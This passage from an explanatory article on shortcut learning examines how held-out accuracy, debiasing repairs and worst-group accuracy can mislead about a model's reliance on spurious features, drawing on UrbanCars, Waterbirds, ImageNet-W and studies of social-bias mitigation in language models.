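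For each dataset, Delzer and Bender trained a standard network and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. They then averaged its accuracy across the four groups in a separate test set, giving each group equal weight.

| Task | Spurious feature | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy, groups weighted equally | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
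| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Tumour in tissue (Camelyon17) | Colour cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

A classifier that used only the spurious feature would score about 98% on validation and 50% on the equally weighted test in the first four tasks. The network for the square task scored very close to both figures. A network that did not use the background and classified the square correctly 95% of the time would have been far better, but this selection rule would have rejected it.

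Training accuracy did not reveal the flaw either. On most of the datasets, the networks had memorised the few conflicting images, so they classified every training image correctly.

Delzer and Bender then applied five repairs:

- Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a small set with equal groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the bird classifier.
- Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with high loss.
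- P-ClArC estimates a direction in the activations that represents the spurious feature, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then picks out the altered images whose true label has stayed the same, and these join the training data.

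CFKD had the highest equally weighted accuracy on six of the nine datasets. On the square task, it raised this figure from 51.1% to 94.5%, while retraining the last layer raised it only to 52.1%. The comparison is not quite even, because CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, while the other four methods received group labels that CFKD did not need. Last-layer retraining was also at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the network had usually already fitted.

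The researchers chose the settings for every repair except CFKD by equally weighted accuracy on the validation set. This is a better criterion than ordinary accuracy, but it is very noisy with so few images. A group of two images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image in that group moves the average over the four groups by 12.5 points.

Suppose a flawed model gets 30% of the images in a conflicting group right, and the validation set has two images from that group. The model has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is about 85%. The developer would then select that model, although it is no better than the rest.

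Selection on validation data also picked a weaker version on the follicle dataset, which had about 20 validation images in its smallest group. The P-ClArC version that did best on validation scored 76.6% on the test data, while a version that differed only in how it estimated the direction would have scored 81.1%.

Choosing by group also requires knowing which images belong to which group. Delzer and Bender tried to identify the groups with SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions behind each prediction. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and those labels were sometimes poor. In one conflicting group of the smiling task, only 20% of the labels were correct. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels produced a model that scored 68.8%, while the unrepaired network scored 72.5%. Validation scores there were so uninformative that Delzer and Bender compare selecting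 a model by them to choosing one at random.

These experiments used one network design and deliberately small datasets, so they don't show that the repairs fail when conflicting examples are plentiful. But they support Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's argument that a method for handling shifted data is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces, since a developer may discard a good model that the repair generated.

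### Flaws that a clean test does expose

Held-out accuracy is good evidence when the flaw is overfitting, the kind of memorisation that a held-out test is designed to detect. If a developer stops training earlier and accuracy on fresh examples rises, the model has become better at new examples of that kind.

Zech and colleagues stress that their networks' failure in new hospitals was a different problem from overfitting. They had taken the usual precautions against it, including stopping training when accuracy on the validation data no longer improved. All their reported scores came from patients whose scans had not been used in training.

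That last precaution guards against data leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the model during training. The NIH collection contains 112,120 scans from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. If the researchers had divided the scans at random, many patients would have had scans in both the training and test sets, and a network could have scored higher by recognising individual patients. They therefore put all of each patient's scans in one set or the other.

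Fixing a leak between training and test data usually lowers the measured accuracy. In an invented example, a fifth of the test scans belong to patients from the training set. The model gets 98% of these right and 80% of the rest, for a reported accuracy of 83.6%. Removing the overlapping patients lowers the figure to 80%, although the model hasn't changed. If the developer then changes the training and the score on the clean test rises to 84%, that is evidence of a real improvement. The leaky test might have shown no improvement from the same change.

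A clean test for a shortcut uses data in which the spurious feature no longer helps predict the label. Testers can build one by giving every group the same number of examples, as Delzer and Bender did for three of their tasks. A rule that uses only the spurious feature then scores 50% in a two-class task, however well it did in training.

High accuracy on such a test is informative. In the square task, the network repaired with CFKD had a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%. With two classes, every wrong answer on a conflicting image is the one that matches the background. The background could therefore have caused errors on at most 11.7% of the images in either conflicting group, compared with 98.2% in the worst group before the repair. This is strong evidence that most of the errors are gone, although the background may still shift the network's output scores without changing its answers.

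A balanced test requires someone to name the spurious feature first. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its questions cover many spurious correlations, rather than one that the testers planted in the training data. The best model tested scored 37.9%.

### Accuracy on the line

Many shifted tests consist of newly collected data, such as photographs from other cameras or later years, and were not built around a known spurious feature. Held-out and shifted accuracy often rise together on such tests, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, documented how regular this pattern can be. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its held-out accuracy.

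With both axes rescaled, the points often fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For 162 models of satellite images, tested on images from later years and from the region where each model did worst, it explained 98.4%. Changing the size of the model, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but rarely away from it.

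This seems to support the usual inference. If better held-out accuracy reliably comes with better accuracy elsewhere, shortcuts that raise held-out accuracy but lower accuracy elsewhere would seem to be rare. But Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with about 95% accuracy on held-out slides scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The spread remained wide when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

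They offer a simple mathematical model of why the line appears. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. For a linear classifier that doesn't depend on this random direction, they prove that

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

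Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% held-out accuracy scores about 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 97.5% scores about 91.5%. The approximation gets better as the number of dimensions grows, because a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so the push hardly affects its answers.

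When a spurious correlation breaks, as when waterbirds start to appear on land, the data shift along the direction that a background-dependent classifier uses, not in a random direction. Miller and colleagues note that in their model, the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data can disappear if someone chooses the direction of the shift with knowledge of the classifiers. Their theorem explains why many ordinary shifts preserve the ranking of models, but it doesn't cover broken spurious correlations, the case that matters most for shortcuts.

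Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use this to criticize the benchmarks themselves. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse in the shifted data or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

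If they are right, a benchmark on which accuracy stays on the line does not test for shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they checked fall into this category. These datasets came from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

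Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training matched the specialised methods on the DomainBed collection of datasets. If relying on shortcuts lowers accuracy on few of those datasets, that result is weak evidence about whether the specialised methods reduce such reliance.

Although a straight line suggests that a benchmark doesn't test for shortcuts, the absence of one doesn't show that it does. Miller and colleagues made the line disappear by adding random noise to test photographs. The line explained only 44% of the variation when the noise was the same in every direction, but 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs. Neither kind of noise reversed a spurious correlation, so testers still need to know what changed between the two datasets.

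A benchmark can also contain both kinds of example, as the chest X-rays did in Salaudeen and colleagues' study of aggregation. They found subsets with a reversed trend in other widely used benchmarks too.

### Familiar backgrounds and new ones

Testers can break a correlation between backgrounds and labels by pairing the training backgrounds with different labels or by using backgrounds the model has never seen. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares the two methods.

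Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of photographs, so the background alone was enough to identify the digit. The repair was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. With four photographs per digit, the results were:

| Test | One network | Ensemble of eight | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
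| Training backgrounds, reshuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% | 4.6 |
| New backgrounds | 45.7% | 67.6% | 21.9 |

In the reshuffled test, the ensemble still failed on most images whose background it had learned to associate with a different digit. A developer who tested only on new backgrounds would have concluded that the ensemble had largely overcome the shortcut. The model has not learned to associate new backgrounds with any digit, so testing on them doesn't show what it would do if the misleading cue were present.

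New backgrounds can also make a model look worse than it is, since a network may misread a digit only because its surroundings are unfamiliar. Accuracy alone does not separate these errors from those caused by losing the shortcut.

With reshuffled backgrounds, a tester can also count how often the model gives the answer that matches the background. With eight photographs per digit, the ensemble raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% and lowered this rate from 26.9% to 16.3%. Since 88.4% and 16.3% add up to 104.7%, the background must still have matched the correct digit in at least 4.7% of the test images. Some of the 16.3% must therefore be correct answers, and even a model that identified every digit correctly would have had a rate above zero.

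Hidayat cautions that the rate does not measure other ways of using the background, and that averaging may cancel the networks' errors without making any single network rely less on the background. The gain also depended on the training method. When the networks were trained with cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, the largest improvement on reshuffled backgrounds was 5.3 points.

The Indiana scans in the pneumonia study were the equivalent of new backgrounds. A model could no longer gain an advantage by knowing the hospital, but the patients, equipment and labelling practices also changed. Testers could instead reshuffle the hospitals by sampling held-out scans from Mount Sinai and NIH so that pneumonia was equally common in both. They would need only a record of where each scan came from, not data from a third hospital.

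## Fixes that move the failure elsewhere

A test built around one spurious feature can show that a repair dealt with that feature, but not what the model uses instead. If a repair makes one cue useless, training tends to strengthen whichever remaining cue most easily predicts the labels. If the data contain a second shortcut that is easier to learn than the intended feature, the repair may replace one flaw with another.

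Khani and Liang saw a mild form of this when a model became slightly more sensitive to earrings after they removed hair colour from its inputs. To see it clearly, researchers need data with at least two known shortcuts and a separate measurement for each.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

*A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, is named after an arcade game in which another mole pops up as soon as the player hits one. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a car in the centre, a background, and a second object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include stop signs and parking meters. Country backgrounds are forest or field roads, and country objects are cows, horses or sheep.

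In the 8,000 training pictures, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match the car in 90.25% of pictures (0.95 × 0.95). Only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 pictures.

The test set contains every combination equally often. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on each one and averaged the results, weighted by how often each combination appears in training. This gives roughly the accuracy an ordinary held-out test would show. They then reported three gaps, the points of accuracy lost relative to this average when the background misleads, when the object misleads, and when both do.

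| Training method | Overall accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| AugMix | 98.2% | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| SUBG, object labels only | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| SUBG, background labels only | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| SUBG, both sets of labels | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
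| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

A negative gap means accuracy was higher than the overall figure. The standard network was right on only about 28% of the pictures in which both cues mislead, but these pictures count for so little that getting all of them right would add less than 0.2 points to overall accuracy.

AugMix trains on randomly distorted versions of each picture. It raised overall accuracy and narrowed the background gap, but the other two gaps widened by about a point. More than half of that widening occurred because the gaps are measured against overall accuracy, which rose. Accuracy when both cues mislead hardly changed, falling from 28.4% to 28.0%. AugMix therefore mostly left the worst failures in place rather than adding to them, but a developer watching overall accuracy would have seen only an improvement.

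SUBG, which discards training pictures until all groups are equally common, had a much larger side effect. When Li and colleagues gave it labels for the object but not the background, it kept about 800 of the 8,000 pictures. In those pictures, the object no longer helped to predict the car, but the background still matched the car about 95% of the time. The object gap disappeared, but the background gap grew to 60.2 points, compared with 15.4 for a standard network selected using the same labels. Accuracy on pictures where only the background is misleading fell from about 82% to 33%. With background labels instead, the object gap grew.

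A developer who knew only about the object would have seen the object gap close completely. With labels for both cues, SUBG nearly closed all three gaps. But the rarest combinations had only about ten training pictures each, so balancing the eight groups left about 80, and overall accuracy fell to 71.1%.

Li and colleagues also applied the same balancing when retraining only the last layer. With object labels, this reduced the object gap less, to 8.6 points, but also widened the background gap less, to 19.1. They describe last-layer retraining as the more conservative choice when some shortcuts may be unknown.

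### When one cue was hiding another

A wider background gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives more weight to the background. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses linear models that add up the evidence from several cues. If the cues are independent given the label and there is unlimited training data, logistic regression assigns each cue a contribution of

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is how often the cue points to the right label. In an invented example, the car's shape is right 90% of the time, and the background and object are each right 95% of the time. Their contributions are then about 2.2, 2.9 and 2.9. A cue adds its contribution when it points to the right label and subtracts it when it points to the wrong one. The model is right if the total is positive.

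| Pictures in which the shape is right | Score with all three cues | Score after the object cue is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither background nor object misleads | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Only the background misleads | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Both mislead | −3.6 | −0.7 |

Removing the object cue turns right answers into wrong ones when only the background misleads. The background still contributes 2.9 to the score, but with the object cue gone, it outweighs the only remaining cue. Alavi calls this "loss of accidental support".

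Accuracy improves on examples where both cues mislead, but this doesn't show that the flaw was removed. Alavi proves that in these linear models, repairing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in particular groups. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They tested four methods with labels for only one cue, using each cue in turn. All eight combinations raised accuracy on pictures in which both cues mislead, but also widened the gap for the unlabelled cue.

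Outvoting probably doesn't explain all of SUBG's results. Once the object stopped misleading the network, accuracy on pictures where both cues mislead should have risen substantially, but it rose only from about 29% to 31%. The network may have started relying more on the background, or it may have learned car shapes less well from a tenth of the data.

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds in which both the background and a watermark predicted the label. Training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Training it to ignore the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background fix and to 85.8% with the watermark fix. It reached 98.2% when Alavi fixed both shortcuts.

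The effect was larger in a harder task, telling cats from dogs in small images with four planted shortcuts. There, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy were in the predicted direction. With eight planted shortcuts, repairing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

One prediction was that further repairs would not affect groups in which every misleading shortcut had already been repaired, but these groups lost 8.5 points on average. The network was poor at recognising the animals themselves, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting some of its mistakes.

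### Shortcuts learned at different times

Some repairs try to find the shortcut without labels. EIIL, for example, trains a network briefly, uses its predictions to guess which examples conflict with a shortcut, and trains a second network to do well on them too. This can fail when the first network has learned only one of several shortcuts.

Li and colleagues measured how often a standard network's predictions on UrbanCars agreed with the background and with the object. After one pass through the training data, the predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

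The length of the first training run determined which shortcut EIIL repaired. With one pass, the background gap fell from 15.3 to 4.2 points while the object gap rose from 11.2 to 24.7. With two passes, the object gap fell to 6.8 and the background gap rose to 21.5. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) similarly reports that, when several shortcuts are present, its measure of how easily a network can learn a feature can miss one that the network learns later.

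### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, this time in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training photographs in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. To measure the watermark's effect, they added a similar transparent watermark to every validation photograph and called the result ImageNet-W.

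The watermark lowered the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average loss across all models tested was 10.7 points. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, which suggests that it treated the watermark as a sign of a carton.

Li and colleagues then tried to repair ImageNet models that relied on texture, background and watermarks, this time retraining only the last layer. One repair, style transfer, repaints the training photographs so that texture becomes a less useful cue. It reduced the accuracy lost on a texture test from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30 before the repair. They point out that repainting preserves the outline of a watermark and can even make it more visible.

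The explanation is plausible, but little evidence supports it. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of cartons, so six points amounts to three photographs. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by almost the same amount before and after (25.4 and 25.9 points).

A comparison between two models of the same design gives stronger evidence. One was trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The other, SWAG, was pretrained on 3.6 billion images before its last layer was trained on ImageNet. SWAG was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 81.9% compared with 81.1%. On drawings and other artistic versions of familiar objects, its accuracy fell by 19.8 points, compared with 50.4 for the ordinary model. But when objects appeared on backgrounds from other classes, SWAG's accuracy fell by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary model.

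### Repairing several shortcuts together

Li and colleagues' own repair, Last Layer Ensemble, alters training pictures in a different way for each known shortcut. On UrbanCars, one kind of alteration swaps the background and another swaps the object. Training on all the altered pictures together can cause conflicts. For example, repainting a photograph can make its watermark clearer. The method therefore trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, plus one for unaltered pictures, on top of a shared network. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture most resembles, and this estimate determines the weight given to each last layer's answer.

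On UrbanCars, this reduced all three gaps to less than six points. Overall accuracy fell from 97.6% to 96.7%, so a developer who judged repairs by overall accuracy would have chosen AugMix instead. On ImageNet, the accuracy lost to the watermark fell from 25.4 to 6.2 points, the loss on the texture test from 69.4 to 61.0, and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 76.39% to 76.25%.

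The method requires developers to know how many shortcuts there are and the type of each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may strengthen unidentified shortcuts.

Alavi's method, PEEL, searches for shortcuts by editing the pictures in many ways and checking which edits change the model's score. On UrbanCars, a version that chose edits by studying the model's mistakes closed all three gaps and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. But it selected from ready-made edits that matched the benchmark's shortcuts. When an image generator made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy reached only 72.0%, partly because many edits failed to change the shortcut.

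### Moving from a known cue to a hidden one

Developers often know about one shortcut in a text dataset and suspect there are others. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) recreated this situation in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* with six small datasets, three made of number-sequence pairs and three of sentence pairs. Each dataset contained a real task and two planted cues, and the researchers debiased the models against only one of the cues.

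In one task, for example, the model had to decide whether two sentences used words with the same or opposite meanings. The known cue was a single word, "like" in pairs of one kind and "love" in pairs of the other. The hidden cue was whether both sentences began with the same phrase.

They compared three ways of debiasing the language model BERT. Reweighting gives less weight to training examples that the known cue predicts. Product of experts combines the model's predictions with those of the known cue during training, so that the model gains little by learning the cue again. Confidence regularization trains the model to be less certain on examples that the cue predicts.

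Each cue's influence was measured on test data in which the cues were unrelated to each other and to the right answer. If a cue doesn't influence a model, the model's answers should match it about 50% of the time. The table shows the results for reweighting.

| Task | Agreement with known cue, before → after | Agreement with hidden cue, before → after | Accuracy with neither cue present, before → after |
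|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is larger | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Which sum is larger | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Is a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Same or opposite meaning | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
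| Who a pronoun refers to | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100.0% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

By the first measure, the repair worked every time. But agreement with the hidden cue rose in all six tasks, and the models were barely better at the tasks. Outvoting could again explain part of the rise, since a known cue that determines nearly every answer leaves few for the hidden cue to determine, but the hidden cue still determined many more answers after the repair.

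The models' predictions agreed with the hidden cue more often in 15 of the 18 combinations of task and method. The three exceptions all used confidence regularization, which also tended to remove less of the known cue's influence. On the pronoun task, for example, the predictions of the model trained with this method still agreed with the known cue 68.3% of the time.

Ravichander and colleagues also tested reweighting on datasets with no hidden cue. It raised accuracy on the first-number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, but lowered it by 2 to 10 points on the sum, word-meaning and logic tasks. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, so removing the only planted shortcut did not lead the model to learn them.

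### Trading one social bias for another

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for similar effects when reducing social stereotypes in language models. They applied four debiasing techniques to ten models, targeting one kind of stereotype at a time (gender, race, religion or profession), and then measured all four kinds. This produced 160 debiased models or settings and 640 measurements.

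Their benchmark, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence and three ways to continue it, one stereotyped, one that contradicts the stereotype, and one unrelated. The coherence score is the percentage of items in which the model prefers at least one of the relevant continuations to the unrelated one. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped continuation to the contradicting one, so 50 means no overall preference. The main measure combines the two:

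combined score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The combined score improved significantly in 20.6% of cases for the targeted stereotype, but worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases for untargeted stereotypes. When the researchers targeted race, for example, the average score fell by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession.

The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so these figures don't show that stereotyping itself increased in 31.5% of cases. For example, a hypothetical model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 would have a combined score of 72. If a repair brought the stereotype score to an ideal 50 but lowered coherence to 70, the combined score would fall to 70. Many of the repairs also failed to reduce the stereotype they targeted. One technique succeeded in only 35% of its runs.

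Chand and colleagues found beneficial side effects too. The largest benefits and the largest harms both occurred for religion, and they suggest this may be because the benchmark had only 78 religion items. But a separate analysis using only the stereotype score also found many cases where the targeted stereotype weakened and others grew stronger.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) gives a clearer example of rising accuracy that hides a new failure. The researchers trained three language models on questions about gender, then tested them on nine kinds of social bias. Overall accuracy rose for every kind of bias in every model, with average gains of 14.5, 7.6 and 3.7 points.

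Half of the test questions gave enough information to choose an answer. The other half did not, and the right response to those was something like "unknown". On the questions without enough information, accuracy about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and one model also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. Larger gains on the answerable questions had hidden these losses. Some of the gain in the most improved model came from giving more answers in the required format.

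A single instruction can also raise accuracy on questions about one bias and lower it on questions about another. *CogBias* (2026) tested debiasing instructions on three language models. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points on questions about the illusion of control (the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events) but fell by 21.0 points on questions about hyperbolic discounting (the tendency to put too much weight on immediate rewards).

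### Copying a repaired model

A flaw can also return after a successful repair, when developers use the repaired model to train a smaller one. In this process, called distillation, the smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of the repaired model (the teacher). Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested distillation with eight debiasing methods on image and text tasks.

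Smaller students scored lower than their debiased teachers, by an average of 5.1 points on ordinary tests and 7.3 on shifted ones. One would expect a smaller model to do somewhat worse on both, so the extra drop on shifted tests is better evidence that the students relied more on shortcuts. Larger teachers didn't reliably produce more robust students, and distillation worked best when teacher and student were similar in size.

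Cheng and colleagues also compared each student with a model of the same size that was debiased without a teacher. Distillation improved accuracy on ordinary tests but made almost no difference on shifted tests. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have preferred the distilled model, although it was no more robust.

Three changes reduced the differences between teachers and students. The most effective was using better training data, which for the image tasks meant data in which each group was equally common. The others were distilling through a series of gradually smaller models and starting the student with some of the teacher's weights.

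### How often repairs have side effects

None of these results shows how often repairs in general cause side effects. Li and colleagues and Ravichander and colleagues chose or built datasets with several strong shortcuts, which makes side effects easier to find. The closest general figure comes from a 2024 study by Chen and others, which Paraschou and colleagues cite. In that study, methods that improved fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of cases on average, and up to 88.3%.

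Some repairs had no such side effect. On UrbanCars, Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, narrowed all three gaps. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as AugMix's (98.3% and 98.2%), but it was right on 36.5% of the pictures in which both cues mislead, compared with 28.0% for AugMix.

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) describes a fix that weakened two shortcuts at once. Language models that extracted information from medical notes often inferred drug use just because a note mentioned alcohol or smoking. When the researchers asked one model to reason step by step, these errors fell from 66.2% to 33.8% in notes that mentioned alcohol, and from 61.1% to 25.9% in notes that mentioned smoking.

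Repairs can also help with biases they did not target. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people in *Debias It Yourself*, and found that bias fell by up to 14.8% on dimensions the repair had not covered. In *Spurious Tool Use*, an extra reward for using tools only when necessary almost eliminated searches triggered by the misleading cue, while accuracy stayed the same or improved.

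A repair without side effects on one dataset may have them on another. Spectral decoupling, a penalty on large output scores, narrowed the object gap on UrbanCars from 11.2 to 3.6 points and left the background gap almost unchanged. When Li and colleagues used it to train a full network on ImageNet, the background gap rose from 5.5 to 10.9 points.

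## Worst-group accuracy and its limits

Researchers who study spurious correlations usually report worst-group accuracy alongside overall accuracy. It doesn't depend on how common each group is:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of P(the prediction is correct, given that the example belongs to g)

With the aligned and conflicting examples as two groups, the three invented models from earlier have worst-group accuracies of 20% for model A, 15% for model B, and 92% for model C, which ignores the background. This ranking is the reverse of the one given by overall accuracy on the mostly aligned test set.

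Accuracy on any mixture of the groups also can't fall below the worst-group accuracy, because it is a weighted average of the group accuracies. If the pictures within each group stay the same, model C will be right at least 92% of the time, however many birds appear on the wrong background. For model A, the minimum is only 20%.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues used the same reasoning to design a training method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO):

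1. Label every training example with its group and give each group a starting weight.
2. Draw an example and calculate the model's loss on it.
3. Raise the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high.
5. Repeat with further examples.

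With ordinary settings, this method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but left it at 41.1% on the CelebA hair-colour task. A large network can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its training loss then approaches zero in every group, so the method has no group with high loss to give more weight to, even though the network still often misclassifies new pictures from the rare groups.

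Group DRO worked much better when the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. One way was to stop training after a single pass through the data, which on Waterbirds gave an average accuracy of 93.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%. An ordinarily trained network stopped at the same point had nearly the same average accuracy, 93.8%, but a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7%.

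The researchers then tuned each method separately. They also tested upweighting, which samples every group equally often. In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, the groups are based on the label and on whether the second sentence contains a negation word.

| Training method | Waterbirds: average / worst group | CelebA: average / worst group | MultiNLI: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% | 82.8% / 66.4% |
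| Upweighting | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 81.2% / 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

### Someone has to label the groups

Calculating worst-group accuracy requires knowing the group of every test example. Many methods described as working without group labels avoid them only during training. For example, *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers groups while training the network, but then uses validation data with true group labels to fit the last layer and choose the final version.

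Developers can sometimes choose a model without group labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods and 12 datasets. They tried choosing the version with the best accuracy in its worst class, which requires only the ordinary class labels. On six datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 1.8 points below the best possible choice with this method, and 15.0 points below it when they chose by overall accuracy. They still needed group labels to measure these differences.

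Other researchers try to discover the groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, train a network and then separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. If the network has learned the shortcut first, most of its errors should be conflicting examples. Suppose the background matches the label in a fraction ρ of the pictures, and the network's answer departs from the background in a fraction ε of them. The share of conflicting examples among its errors is then

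(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, but it drops to 17% if ε rises to 0.2. So the method works best on a network that follows the shortcut almost all the time, and is less suited to checking one that has been only partly repaired.

On Waterbirds, the "hard" landbird group contained 82% of the landbirds on water. The "easy" group contained 92% of the landbirds on land, so up to 8% of those may have ended up in the hard group. Landbirds on land are 19 times as common in the training data as landbirds on water, so the hard group could contain about 270 landbirds on land and only 150 on water. Its accuracy would then mostly reflect performance on landbirds on land. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches are the shortcut for "benign", the method isolated only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch.

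Garg and colleagues still reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without using group labels in training or validation, compared with 63.3% for standard training. Discovered groups may therefore help improve a model even when they are too impure for evaluating it.

### Small groups and noisy minimums

Suppose the worst group has 50 test examples and the model gets 80% of them right. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way. A repair that seems to raise worst-group accuracy from 75% to 83% may have had no effect. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples, and examples are hardest to find for rare groups.

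Taking the minimum biases worst-group accuracy downward. If four groups each have 50 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%, because sampling error usually puts at least one group below its true accuracy. With 64 groups, it will average about 66%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows the same problem in common measures of disparity, which exaggerate the differences between groups because they ignore sampling error.

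This bias matters less for a model that does very badly on one group, since that group will almost always score lowest. It mostly lowers the scores of models that do about equally well on every group, as a successfully repaired model should.

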